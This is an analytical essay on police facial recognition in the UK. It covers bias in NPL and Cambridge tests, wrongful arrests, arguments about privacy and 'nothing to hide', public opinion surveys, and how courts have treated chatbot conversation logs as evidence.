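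Essex Police, which had also considered Corsight's software, commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge. Researchers sent 188 volunteers past the cameras during a real deployment, and the system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to the BBC's *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software*. NPL's higher figure of 89 per cent came from sunny days, and its volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached. Those conditions could explain some of the gap, as could differences in software version, threshold or cameras. A force should not assume that it will get the higher figure on its own streets.

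The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black volunteers than others. *Algorithm bias halts Essex police facial recognition trial* (2026) gives the difference for Black people as 27 per cent. This result concerns correct matches, so a Black suspect on the list was more likely to be caught than a white one. NPL also found a higher recognition rate for Black men (94 per cent) than for white men (86 per cent), but the difference could have been due to chance. Essex paused its deployments and later said it was confident they could resume now that the software had been updated.

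### The search that was in use all along

The clearest evidence of bias concerns retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images. Police make around 25,000 of these searches a month. *Facial Recognition Technologies*, published by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in December 2025, reports a test of the database's Cognitec software with the same volunteers and a similar set of 180,000 custody photographs. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who were not.

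When the software returned the closest faces with no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, NPL saw no false results, and the software found 91.9 per cent of the people who were in the database. At 0.8, it found 99.0 per cent, but 2.7 per cent of searches for people who were not in the database returned someone else. At 0.7, that false result rate rose to 32.6 per cent.

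The averages do not show the large differences between groups. The table gives the live system's false alerts for the full test list of 180,000. The two products' thresholds are not comparable.

| Group | Database search: wrong person returned (0.8) | Database search: right person found (0.9) | Live system: false alert (50) | Live system: right person found (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% | 0.00% | 89.2% |
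| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% | 0.44% | 92.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% | 2.67% | 87.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% | 0.59% | 94.3% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% | 0.00% | 88.8% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.00% | 86.5% |

When NPL searched for women who were not in the test database, the search returned someone else one time in ten for Black women and about one time in 1,000 for white women. A woman whose old custody photograph is wrongly returned may become a suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, so each search has about a hundred times as many chances of a false match at the same threshold.

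NPL then estimated who would appear as the top false match if the police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9 per cent of these false matches, compared with about 1 per cent of arrests. Asian men would be 27 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent of arrests. White men would still be the largest group, at 29 per cent, although they made up 69 per cent of arrests.

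The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the software is more likely to return the wrong people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It does not give the threshold that police use, but says that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In NPL's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. If the figure comes from the same test, the police were using a threshold at which the bias was large.

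Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year, having learned of NPL's findings in September 2024. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

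Their complaint had some substance. Blurred stills from a shop camera score lower than the clear photographs in NPL's test, so a strict threshold would discard more correct matches in real cases. But the fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many of the lost leads were useful. The police chose to keep these leads and rely on officers to spot the wrong ones. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. It called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that the police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards".

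The Home Office bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's separate test of the software, at some settings it is highly accurate and has no significant variation between groups. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. Police leaders reissued their training, and ministers asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the searches. Better software will help only if forces use the recommended settings, and the events of 2024 are a reason to publish those settings.

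### When officers do not catch the mistake

The main safeguard is that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check a match before anyone acts on it. It failed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, whom police arrested in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. A search had returned his photograph from an earlier arrest that led to no charge. He spent ten hours in a cell. Wilding reports that when Choudhury asked whether the suspect looked anything like him, the interviewing officers laughed at the lack of resemblance. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that bias in the technology might have contributed to the arrest, but said it was not racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves.

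In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd in a list of possible matches. According to NPCC documents from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That figure depends on forces recognising their own mistakes and on suspects learning that a search led police to them.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and had to be backed by other evidence before they acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* coverage. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the results. They also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed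 several faces, and that the software was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

Officers choose whose faces to scan, and software that was equally accurate for every group would not change that. South Wales Police used phones to check the faces of 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those selected, compared with about 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The force said the figures raised concerns and that it was reviewing its approach. With so few scans, a few busy officers could account for much of the gap, but changing the software's match threshold would not remove it.

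### Whose statistics are out of date?

Sampson thinks opponents of police facial recognition rely on results from software that is too old to be worth judging. In the 2025 chapter he writes that a decade is "an aeon" in biometrics, and that confronting police chiefs with such figures is "jousting with fossils". He is right that the technology has improved a great deal. Error rates from the Met's first trials are poor evidence about the system it uses now, and a critic who quotes them without a date is misleading people.

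But the police were using outdated software in the national database every day when Sampson made this argument. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 when the manufacturer had reached 5.9. Cognitec says that its later upgrades greatly reduced bias. Critics also could not have quoted the newer results in 2024, because the police and the Home Office had not published them. Sampson concedes that forces had been slow to provide enough performance data to dispel suspicions of bias.

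Sampson cites the Met's decision to commission NPL as an answer to the older figures. In the chapter's accepted manuscript, the footnote for NPL's findings is a placeholder, "Xxxx which found that xxxxx", though the published edition may have replaced it. The findings support a narrower claim than his, because bias depends on the product, the threshold and the list. A good result for the Met's live system cannot be used to answer criticism of a different search by another force.

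### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Sampson makes a similar argument about the age of CCTV research. He calls decades of research on whether public cameras affect crime "voluminous, energetic and inconclusive", and doubts its relevance to devices that can search for a particular person. For a summary, he cites Coretta Phillips's 1999 review, which found that CCTV could deter property crime but had mixed results for violence and disorder.

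That review is itself rather old. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Eric Piza and colleagues pooled 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras, relative to comparison areas. This result is modest but clearer than "inconclusive". The effect was largest in car parks, and it was larger where staff actively monitored the cameras and where other measures accompanied them.

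The CCTV research also has some bearing on LFR. If cameras work better when someone is watching and can respond, a system that alerts nearby officers might work better still. But LFR looks for people already on a list, so it would not flag a first-time thief. Sampson calls it a "reasonable hypothesis" that the new cameras will affect offending in ways the old ones could not. The hypothesis is reasonable, but he has less evidence for it because he sets aside the CCTV research.

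The Metropolitan Police's best evidence on crime comes from Croydon. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. Like arrest counts without a comparison team, these figures can't show how much the cameras contributed without a comparison area. If crime in similar parts of London fell by, say, 8 per cent over those months, the cameras could account for only the remaining 2.5 points. Wilding examined an earlier claim that some crimes had fallen by 12 per cent in the ward with the cameras, and found that crime had risen in one of the areas immediately around them and in three of the six neighbouring wards, so some crime may have moved there.

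According to Big Brother Watch, a Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime during or after live facial recognition deployments in Essex. A small effect from a van that visits for a few hours would be hard to detect, so the study does not rule one out. Fixed cameras are easier to evaluate. The Met plans to install them in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. It could choose at random which of several suitable streets get them first, then publish the crime figures for all the streets.

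## Privacy, "nothing to hide" and public consent

Even if the fixed cameras in Soho turn out to reduce crime, some people who walk past them will object to the scans. A common reply is that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to fear. William Hague, then foreign secretary, gave the House of Commons this assurance on 10 June 2013, after newspapers revealed how widely American and British intelligence agencies monitored communications. The Japan Times' *The NSA has us all trapped* (2013) reported the statement and cited journalists protecting their sources, for example, as people with nothing to hide but good reason to worry.

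Many people agree with Hague. McDonald (2026) reports in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* that 54 per cent of 2,000 British adults thought people who had not committed a crime should not worry about police using LFR. In the same poll, which a biometric security company commissioned, 61 per cent feared that errors could wrongly implicate them. The figures total 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of respondents held both views.

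Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, made a more careful version of the argument in a 2020 speech, which Sampson quotes in his 2025 chapter. She said that concern about cameras scanning "law-abiding citizens", without storing their images, felt "much, much, much smaller" than the public's expectation that police would protect them from "a knife through the chest". Sampson treats this as the same fallacy, which is only partly fair. Dick was weighing a small loss of privacy against a large gain in safety, and evidence could show whether she was right. But her description of the people scanned as law-abiding leaves out what happens when the system mistakes one of them for somebody else.

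### Sampson's six objections

Sampson attacked the "nothing to fear" argument in May 2021, two months after he became Commissioner, in a government blog post called *If you've done nothing wrong…* (2021). He announced five reasons but gave six, because two of them share a number. He repeated the list with small changes in the 2025 chapter, and chapter 12 of the book covers the same subject.

Sampson's first objection to the "nothing to hide" argument is that it reverses the burden of proof. The state normally has to prove guilt, but here people must show that they have done nothing wrong, and it is hard to prove a negative. A defender could answer that being on camera is not an accusation, that the presumption of innocence applies to criminal proceedings, and that a passer-by who triggers no alert has nothing to prove. That answer works for almost everyone on the street, but less well for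 someone who triggers a false alert and then has to persuade an officer that they are not the person on the watchlist.

The next two objections are about databases. First, officials may defer to a record and treat anyone it lists as a wrongdoer as guilty. Second, the record may be wrong, and the person then has to discredit the whole system as well as the entry. Sampson's example is the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches because faulty accounting software showed that money was missing. Some died before the state accepted that they were innocent.

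Innocent people can have something to fear, since Alvi Choudhury was innocent and was still put in a cell. A defender could reply that officers check every match and that the Met's live system produces few false alerts. That would make the risk small but not remove it, and at some software settings the risk is much greater for Black women than for white women.

Sampson's fourth objection is that innocent defendants may plead guilty, as some of the Post Office defendants did, when strong-looking computer evidence makes that the safest choice. This is a weaker argument against surveillance, since any misleading evidence can have the same effect, and better disclosure and legal advice would help more than removing cameras. But a false guilty plea also makes the computer evidence look correct, so the error becomes harder to find.

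The fifth is that people treat an objection to surveillance as a sign of guilt. Sampson compares this to suspecting someone who asks for a lawyer after hearing they are entitled to one. A defender can agree that this inference is wrong, because the main claim does not depend on it. The inference would matter in practice if officers became suspicious of anyone who turned away from a camera.

Sampson finally asks what "wrong" means. Few people could claim to have broken no rules, and his examples include speeding, pretending to be ill to take a day off work, and looking for loopholes in the Covid lockdown rules. The rules also change after the state has installed the equipment. Sampson connects this with function creep, the use of a system or database beyond its approved purpose. A police force can widen a watchlist from murder suspects to shoplifters without any new offence, so function creep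 remains possible even though, as a defender could point out, Parliament has to create new offences and nobody goes on a watchlist for pretending to be ill.

The objections about database errors and the meaning of "wrong" are the strongest, because they apply even to people who have followed every rule. Anyone who promises that the innocent have nothing to fear is relying on unchecked records being accurate, and on future decisions about what counts as wrong that they do not control.

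All six objections depend on something going wrong, but there is also a case against a system that never makes a mistake and is never misused by a government. Jon Crowcroft, writing for the University of Cambridge, argues that people are wrong to assume that things done in secret must be immoral or illegal, since everyone presents themselves differently to friends, employers and strangers. The University of Essex's *Technology and our rights* (2019) describes anonymity as essential to developing a personality and identity, and argues that LFR threatens it by making it possible to track and analyse individuals' actions. On this view, accurate tracking is a harm in itself, though a van that deletes unmatched templates at once does much less of this harm than a network that keeps a record of everyone's movements.

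The philosopher Quentin Skinner replied to Hague in an interview that Sharp (2014) quotes in *Nothing to hide nothing to fear retorts*. Skinner contrasts a liberal idea of freedom, in which people are free as long as nobody coerces them, with a republican one, in which they must also be free from "the possibility of coercion". On the republican view, someone the police could watch at will is less free even if the police never act. Sampson argues similarly at the end of his blog post that the "nothing wrong" argument turns privacy and free speech into things people enjoy only as long as the state allows it. He argues that in a democracy, those who intrude on rights should have to justify it.

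Skinner's argument cannot rule out all police surveillance, because any police force has some power to coerce. It is a better argument for legal limits on surveillance, so that people do not have to depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the cameras.

### The privacy paradox

People who object to police cameras may also unlock their phones with their faces, film visitors with a doorbell and send the footage to the police. Sampson says this seems paradoxical at first, since they are buying their own surveillance equipment for the same reasons the police want it, safety and security. He asks whether the state may infer from this, as he thinks Dick did, that the public would support and expect police facial recognition.

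Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for a gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Sampson traces the idea to Barry Brown's work in 2001. Brown interviewed online shoppers who worried about their privacy but still gave supermarkets their details through loyalty cards. Sampson also mentions research on financial technology customers who recognised security risks but kept using the services.

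As support for the paradox, Sampson cites a 2014 study by Tobias Dienlin and Sabine Trepte, but their results were mixed. In a survey of 595 people, general concern about online privacy did not predict what people disclosed on social networks. More specific attitudes and intentions did help to explain their behaviour. The study suggests that a vague worry is a poor guide to what someone will do, but it does not show that people who share data don't care about privacy.

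Sampson thinks consumer behaviour is also a poor guide to what people will accept from the state. Customers can opt out of a service, or choose what to share with a company in exchange for a discount, but citizens have no such bargain with the police, and little in that relationship relies on express consent. He adds that, outside policing, only informed, freely given consent can make facial recognition lawful. This is overstated, since data protection law has other grounds, such as preventing crime, but his main point does not depend on this claim.

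Errors also have different consequences. A phone that fails to recognise its owner asks for a passcode, while a police system that recognises the wrong person can lead to an arrest. The paradox also treats "the citizen" as one person, but when somebody buys a doorbell camera, the neighbours in its view have not agreed to it.

Some evidence suggests that people make this distinction themselves. CENTRIC, the Sheffield Hallam research centre where Sampson works, surveyed 10,114 people across the UK between April and June 2025 for its *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Of these, 61.3 per cent supported police use of AI, but 39.6 per cent were unwilling to give their own data to train it and only 9.3 per cent were very willing. These answers are compatible because everyone shares the benefit of a better police system, while the people who supply the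 data bear the risk.

### Is there a right to go missing?

Sampson asks in *Remember Privacy?* whether privacy is a right or a freedom. A right puts someone else under a duty, whereas a freedom only means that no rule forbids what you do. Train passengers, for example, are free to look for a seat, but nobody has to give them one.

Sampson notes in a March 2026 column, *Whatever happened to privacy?*, that the UK has no free-standing right to privacy. The courts instead rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This makes little difference when the police carry out the surveillance, because Article 8 binds them and so gives people a limited right to privacy against the state.

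Sampson is more worried about a right to privacy that depends on what people reasonably expect. If cameras keep lowering those expectations, the protection shrinks without anyone changing the law. His main case is *Carpenter v United States* (2018), in which the US Supreme Court considered phone location records that it called "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled". The outcome is more reassuring than his column suggests, because it shows that judges can decide what people are entitled to expect, whatever technology has made normal. Phone tracking was already routine, but the court still held that police generally need a warrant for such records.

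In his 2025 column *Surveillance, identity and the right to go missing*, Sampson suggests that going missing is "more of a freedom than an entitlement". British police have no general obligation to look for someone who chooses to disappear. But they cannot know at first whether the person left willingly, had an accident or is being coerced, and a reassuring message might be a deepfake. They have more reason to search if the person is young or mentally ill. Sampson finds it ironic that losing contact is now so unusual that trying to go missing looks like proof that someone needs to be found.

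Relatives, charities and commercial tracing firms are also free to keep looking for someone who has chosen to disappear, and cash machines, phones and number-plate cameras leave records for them to find. In early 2025 West Midlands Police posted a photograph of a woman who had disappeared in 1972, when she was 16. The public responded quickly, and the police confirmed that she was alive and well after 52 years of what Sampson calls voluntary absence.

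Sampson concludes that a right not to be found now depends on nobody looking. That is probably true of the search itself, but the police can still control what they do after they find someone. They can tell a family that a missing adult is safe without revealing where she lives. A duty to keep her address confidential would give her most of what she wanted when she disappeared, and unlike a ban on searching, it would still let the police help people in danger.

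### People the state has to hide

Some people need anonymity to stay safe. Sampson lists people rebuilding their lives after abusive relationships, witnesses in organised crime cases, prisoners released after notorious offences, and undercover officers. The state may have promised to hide them. They are also good counterexamples to Hague's argument, because all of them have something to hide even though most have done nothing wrong.

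Sampson returned to the problem in *Exposed* in December 2025, when Operation Kenova, the investigation into a British agent inside the IRA, published its report. He points out that some intelligence sources need protection for life. Traditionally they were given new identities, but their faces stay the same, so anyone with a face search tool can compare a recent picture with photographs from a graduation, an amateur theatre production or a park run. Banks and other services also use biometrics to detect people pretending to be somebody else, as protected witnesses must. Domestic law can restrict the host country's police, but it will not stop a hostile state or a determined criminal.

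A live facial recognition van is a fairly small part of this problem. If a protected witness is not on the watchlist, the system should delete her facial template without identifying her. A large database that still holds her old photograph under her old name poses a greater danger, as does a public search tool that collects pictures from the internet.

Making these systems ignore protected people would require a template of each person's face, so somebody would have to compile a list of everyone in hiding. A stolen copy would be extremely valuable to the people looking for them. Collecting less facial data and deleting it sooner would be safer, but these limits would have to apply to everybody, because a system that cannot recognise protected people cannot make an exception for them. The state therefore has its own reasons to limit the surveillance of people who are not in hiding.

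### What people accept

Sampson says public attitudes are ambivalent, citing a 2023 study by Ezzeddine and colleagues. He also says people are reportedly growing more uncomfortable with some new forms of state surveillance, but the source he cites is a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, and a single survey cannot show a trend. Support in that survey also depended on the question asked. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports that about 70 per cent supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, but only 49 per cent supported it in day-to-day policing with safeguards.

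The most detailed recent figures for England and Wales come from an online survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over, which the Home Office commissioned in January 2025 and published as *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The researchers drew a random sample from a large panel, added extra people from ethnic minorities and weighted the results. Overall, 64 per cent supported police use of facial recognition and 11 per cent opposed it, but only 14 per cent supported it strongly. Just a quarter had heard a lot or a fair amount about it before the survey.

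The researchers then described four uses and asked how acceptable each was.

| Use | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a suspect's picture after a crime | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| Live camera looking for vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Live camera looking for suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Officer photographing a person to check identity | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

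The Home Office describes live searches for suspects as acceptable to 88 per cent of people. That figure includes the 29 per cent who said "sometimes", a position that many critics of the technology could share. Respondents read a description that covered the van, the watchlist and an officer reviewing the match, but did not mention false alerts, the length of the watchlist or the number of passers-by scanned.

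Public acceptance depended on the place and the crime. While 81 per cent accepted live cameras at airports and 61 per cent on high streets and in shopping centres, only 37 per cent accepted them on residential streets. Of those who had said live searches for suspects were never acceptable, 54 per cent made an exception for murder. People were slightly more willing to accept live cameras for finding vulnerable people than for finding suspects. However, Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that London's police do not use LFR to find missing people and mainly use it to make arrests for theft. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly and wants the police to pause LFR's expansion.

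Other surveys show how easily wording can change the result. In the Home Office survey, 23 per cent chose feeling personally safer from a list of benefits. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 54 per cent of people asked about LFR vans on their own high street said they would feel safer. Asked to choose, 53 per cent were willing to lose some privacy in public spaces if this helped the police catch more criminals, and 24 per cent put privacy first. That question assumes that the cameras do catch more criminals, which is disputed.

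The word "AI" seems to make people more cautious. The Police Foundation's *London and technology poll June 2026* (2026) found that only 33 per cent of Londoners supported police use of AI in general and 40 per cent opposed it, but 60 per cent or more supported almost every specific use. CENTRIC found a similar range across 32 imagined scenarios, with acceptance at 62.4 per cent for identifying possible perpetrators of child sexual exploitation and 27.4 per cent for an AI that answers emergency calls. Support for "police AI" is therefore a poor measure of support for LFR.

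Sampson overinterprets the CENTRIC figures in his column *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*. He writes that 61.3 per cent supported police AI "provided it came with" strong accountability and safeguards, but that figure comes from a question about support, and the demand for safeguards comes from other questions. More people, 75.5 per cent, wanted a mandatory accountability process before police deploy AI, and fewer than 20 per cent thought there was enough accountability already. In Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026), more than four in ten people said police should use facial recognition only once laws are in place to regulate it.

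Support in London has also fallen. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) reports that 77 per cent of Londoners supported using LFR to identify violent criminals in the year to June 2026, down seven percentage points from the year before. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, says in the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* that about 80 per cent of Londoners support "its use". If he was relying on MOPAC's question, he omitted that it asked about identifying violent criminals. The cameras mostly lead to arrests for theft, and answers to that question cannot establish support for using them that way.

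### Does a majority settle it?

British police describe their work as policing by consent, meaning that they depend on the public's general approval rather than each person's permission. Majority support is therefore relevant evidence. But most people who answer a national survey are not among those the cameras scan most often.

In the Home Office results, for example, 79 per cent of respondents thought using LFR in high-crime areas was always or usually acceptable, compared with 36 per cent for low-crime areas. Many of the 79 per cent presumably do not live in high-crime areas. Residents of those areas might be just as supportive, since they suffer most of the crime, but the published results do not report their answers separately.

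White respondents were more likely than others to support police facial recognition, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live cameras. Lack of information probably doesn't explain Black respondents' opposition, because they were also more likely to have heard a lot or a fair amount about police use. The survey included only 207 Black respondents, so a percentage for that group could easily be seven points too high or too low.

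Most Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity Londoners in MOPAC's 2022–23 survey supported using LFR to identify serious criminals. Support was 80 per cent among Londoners overall, five points lower among Black Londoners, eight points lower among those of mixed ethnicity and seven points higher among Asian Londoners. The Police Foundation's poll suggests that ethnic groups may disagree more about police power than about the technology. Londoners as a whole were more likely to think the police had too little power than too much, by 43 to 32 per cent, while those from ethnic minorities were more likely to think the police had too much, by 39 to 32 per cent.

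A small group could still strongly oppose a deployment that a national majority supports. If every member of a group making up 5 per cent of the population objected, and 67 per cent of everyone else approved, overall support would be 64 per cent. A force that wants to know whether a deployment is acceptable should therefore ask people who live and work near the cameras, and people whom its officers have wrongly stopped. MOPAC could already do some of this. It surveys 19,200 Londoners, or about 600 for each of the 32 boroughs, enough to estimate support in Croydon to within about four percentage points if it asks every respondent the question.

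In July 2026 the London Assembly backed live facial recognition "when deployed lawfully and transparently" and called on the mayor and the head of the Met to ask every borough council whether it supported the technology (*Mayor should gauge London Boroughs’ support for Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). A council's view is more local than a national survey, but it too may represent a majority that is rarely scanned.

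The problem is most serious for handheld searches, because officers choose whose face to photograph. The Met is trialling them with 100 officers, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that the police can scan people's faces without their consent. Handheld searches were the least accepted of the four uses in the Home Office survey. In that survey, 57 per cent thought a search was always or usually acceptable when the person had refused to give their details, which is when an officer might most want to use one. Most of these respondents are unlikely to be stopped, whereas officers in South Wales disproportionately chose to scan people from ethnic minorities.

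## Phones, doorbells and shop cameras as sources for the police

The police increasingly depend on images they had no part in making. After a serious incident, most forces now ask the public for footage from phones, doorbells and dashcams. Sampson describes this in the 2025 chapter as a shift from images "of" the citizen to images "from" the citizen. He expects the state to rely less on its own cameras and more on those owned by others.

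The police may soon receive some of this footage live. In August 2024 the New South Wales government announced BluLink, which lets people who call the emergency number stream video to the police, so that officers can see a scene before they reach it. Private collection of evidence is also spreading beyond images. Sampson cites a report that Tesco gave delivery drivers DNA kits because customers were spitting at them. The police would normally use legal powers to take a DNA sample from a suspect, but with these kits a driver collects the sample and hands it over.

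The Surveillance Camera Code gives no guidance on how the police should share, keep or use footage from the public, because it applies only to cameras that police and local authorities run themselves. Data protection law still applies to a doorbell clip once the police hold it, and prosecutors must disclose footage that could help the defence. But nobody has the job of checking how often forces ask for such footage, how much of it shows bystanders, or when they delete it.

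A caller who sends the police live video of a fight from a window is a witness, but becomes closer to a police agent if an operator asks them to walk round the corner for a better view. Sampson points to cases from the early 1990s about householders who let officers watch suspects from their homes. The courts treated these householders much like informers, whose identities may need protection because suspects could retaliate. Someone who shares doorbell footage may face the same risk, since the camera angle can reveal which house it came from.

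### Why rankings of surveilled cities disagree

Lists of the world's most surveilled cities mostly leave out these private cameras. Comparitech, a technology review site, counts mainly cameras used by government bodies and ranks Hyderabad first outside China. PetaPixel's *These Cities Have the Most Surveillance Cameras in The World* (2025) reports another study, which ranked Washington, D.C. first by counting cameras that governments control or can access, relative to both population and area. Comparitech has stopped publishing figures per square mile because there is no central source and estimates vary wildly.

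The numbers behind such lists are also unreliable. In his December 2024 column *Revealed*, Sampson recalls that when he asked British police forces and councils in 2023 how many cameras they had, most did not know. Many street cameras are broken or unwatched, and counting them leaves out dashcams, drones, satellites and the national number-plate system. AI makes the count even less useful because software can search footage that nobody would have had time to watch, so a city with 1,000 searchable cameras may be able to follow a person better than one with 10,000 that only record.

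Sampson calls the rankings "nonsensical" in *Remember Privacy?* and would rather compare how openly police forces use AI. He is right about the rankings, but a local count can be useful. A council that does not know how many cameras it has can hardly judge whether it needs them all. Comparitech found that many cities are connecting private cameras to police networks, and residents would benefit from knowing how many cameras are connected.

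### Does a device have the right to remain silent?

The title question of Sampson's book is about what people say to their devices. In the December 2024 column, he quickly dismisses the literal version because a robot cannot testify or be convicted, and so has no use for a right to silence. The harder question is whether the robot's owner has any protection.

In England and Wales, the police must caution suspects before questioning them about an offence. An officer tells them that they need not say anything, that it may harm their defence if they stay silent about something they later rely on in court, and that their answers may become evidence. The warning about silence reflects a 1994 Act that lets courts draw conclusions from it in some circumstances. American police give the Miranda warning, named after a 1966 Supreme Court case, when they question someone in custody. It includes the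 right to a lawyer, and prosecutors generally cannot use a suspect's silence after it as evidence of guilt.

Both rules protect people from pressure to answer police questions. Someone who asks a chatbot how to launder money is not under that pressure, and the record of the chat, like a diary, already exists when the police arrive. It would be different if officers secretly used a chatbot to question a suspect, because an English judge can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair.

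Sampson imagines a crime boss who confesses to "AI Jesus", an installation in a chapel in Lucerne. He thinks the confession would have only contractual protection, and expects that to fail as it did for the Boston College tapes. The tapes were interviews that former Northern Irish paramilitaries gave to an American oral history project on a promise of confidentiality. Police investigating old murders obtained some of them through the US courts.

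In Sampson's other scenarios, a device's silence would not always help the defendant. The device may hold data that clears them, or the only explanation of a computer error that led to the charge. Its manufacturer might prefer not to disclose such an error, so Sampson suggests "candour by design" for AI in critical work such as policing. A system that disclosed its own faults would have helped the Post Office defendants.

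British police can often seize a suspect's phone or smart speaker during an arrest or a search under warrant. A victim or witness can agree to let them extract data. If a company holds the data, investigators can ask a judge to order the company to produce it. Since 2022, an agreement has let them send orders for serious cases directly to American companies. With the right authorisation, they can require someone to disclose a password, and refusing can be a crime.

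Some communications have stronger protection. The police cannot normally read a suspect's exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also restricts access to confidential records that professionals, clergy and others hold about a person's health or spiritual counselling. It is unclear whether a chatbot company's records could qualify. Even if they could, the restriction depends on who holds the record, so it probably would not cover a copy on the suspect's own phone.

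### What courts have done with chatbot logs

An American judge ruled on the lawyer question in February 2026. The FBI had arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and searched his home. Agents seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which he had worked out possible defences. Heppner claimed the documents were privileged, meaning the government could not read them.

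In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim of privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to third parties, including government regulators. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, and the results did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff allowed that a chatbot might count as a lawyer's agent if a client uses it on the lawyer's instructions.

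English law seems likely to reach the same result. *Court warns of witness coaching by AI*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says that conversations with a public AI tool cannot be privileged because they are not confidential, and that courts already order people to disclose them.

A witness's chats may be revealed as well as a suspect's. In an English rape trial, the defence questioned the complainant's account of where they had been that night. The complainant went home and found screenshots to support it. The judge then ordered a full download of their phone, which revealed an AI-written summary of their account and 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. English law forbids coaching witnesses, and the judge stopped the trial.

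The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June 2026. Lady Justice May (2026) explained in *R v FGD* that the complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using the AI. The chat was also easier to deal with than ordinary coaching, because the jury could see everything the AI had suggested. But the court was uneasy about the order to download the whole phone, and warned that complainants who use AI to prepare may face a more intrusive search of their online lives. In this case, a dispute about one person's movements on one evening ended with the defence having access to the contents of their phone. Some people may hesitate to report a rape if they know this can happen.

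Prosecutors have had mixed results with chatbot logs. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 American cases in two years that used them. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Jurors at his trial heard that he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). He had made the requests months before the fire. AInauten's *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial* reports that the jury split 10–2 in his favour and the judge declared a mistrial. Even with a record of what someone typed, a jury still has to decide whether the person was planning something, fantasising or just curious.

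### Ferguson's warning about warrants

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, writes about the same devices in *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* (2026). Like Sampson, he thinks people now do much of the state's surveillance for it. His examples include a man whose account of escaping a house fire did not match his pacemaker data. But Sampson is mainly interested in how the police should account for using such data, while Ferguson doubts they should be able to get so much of it.

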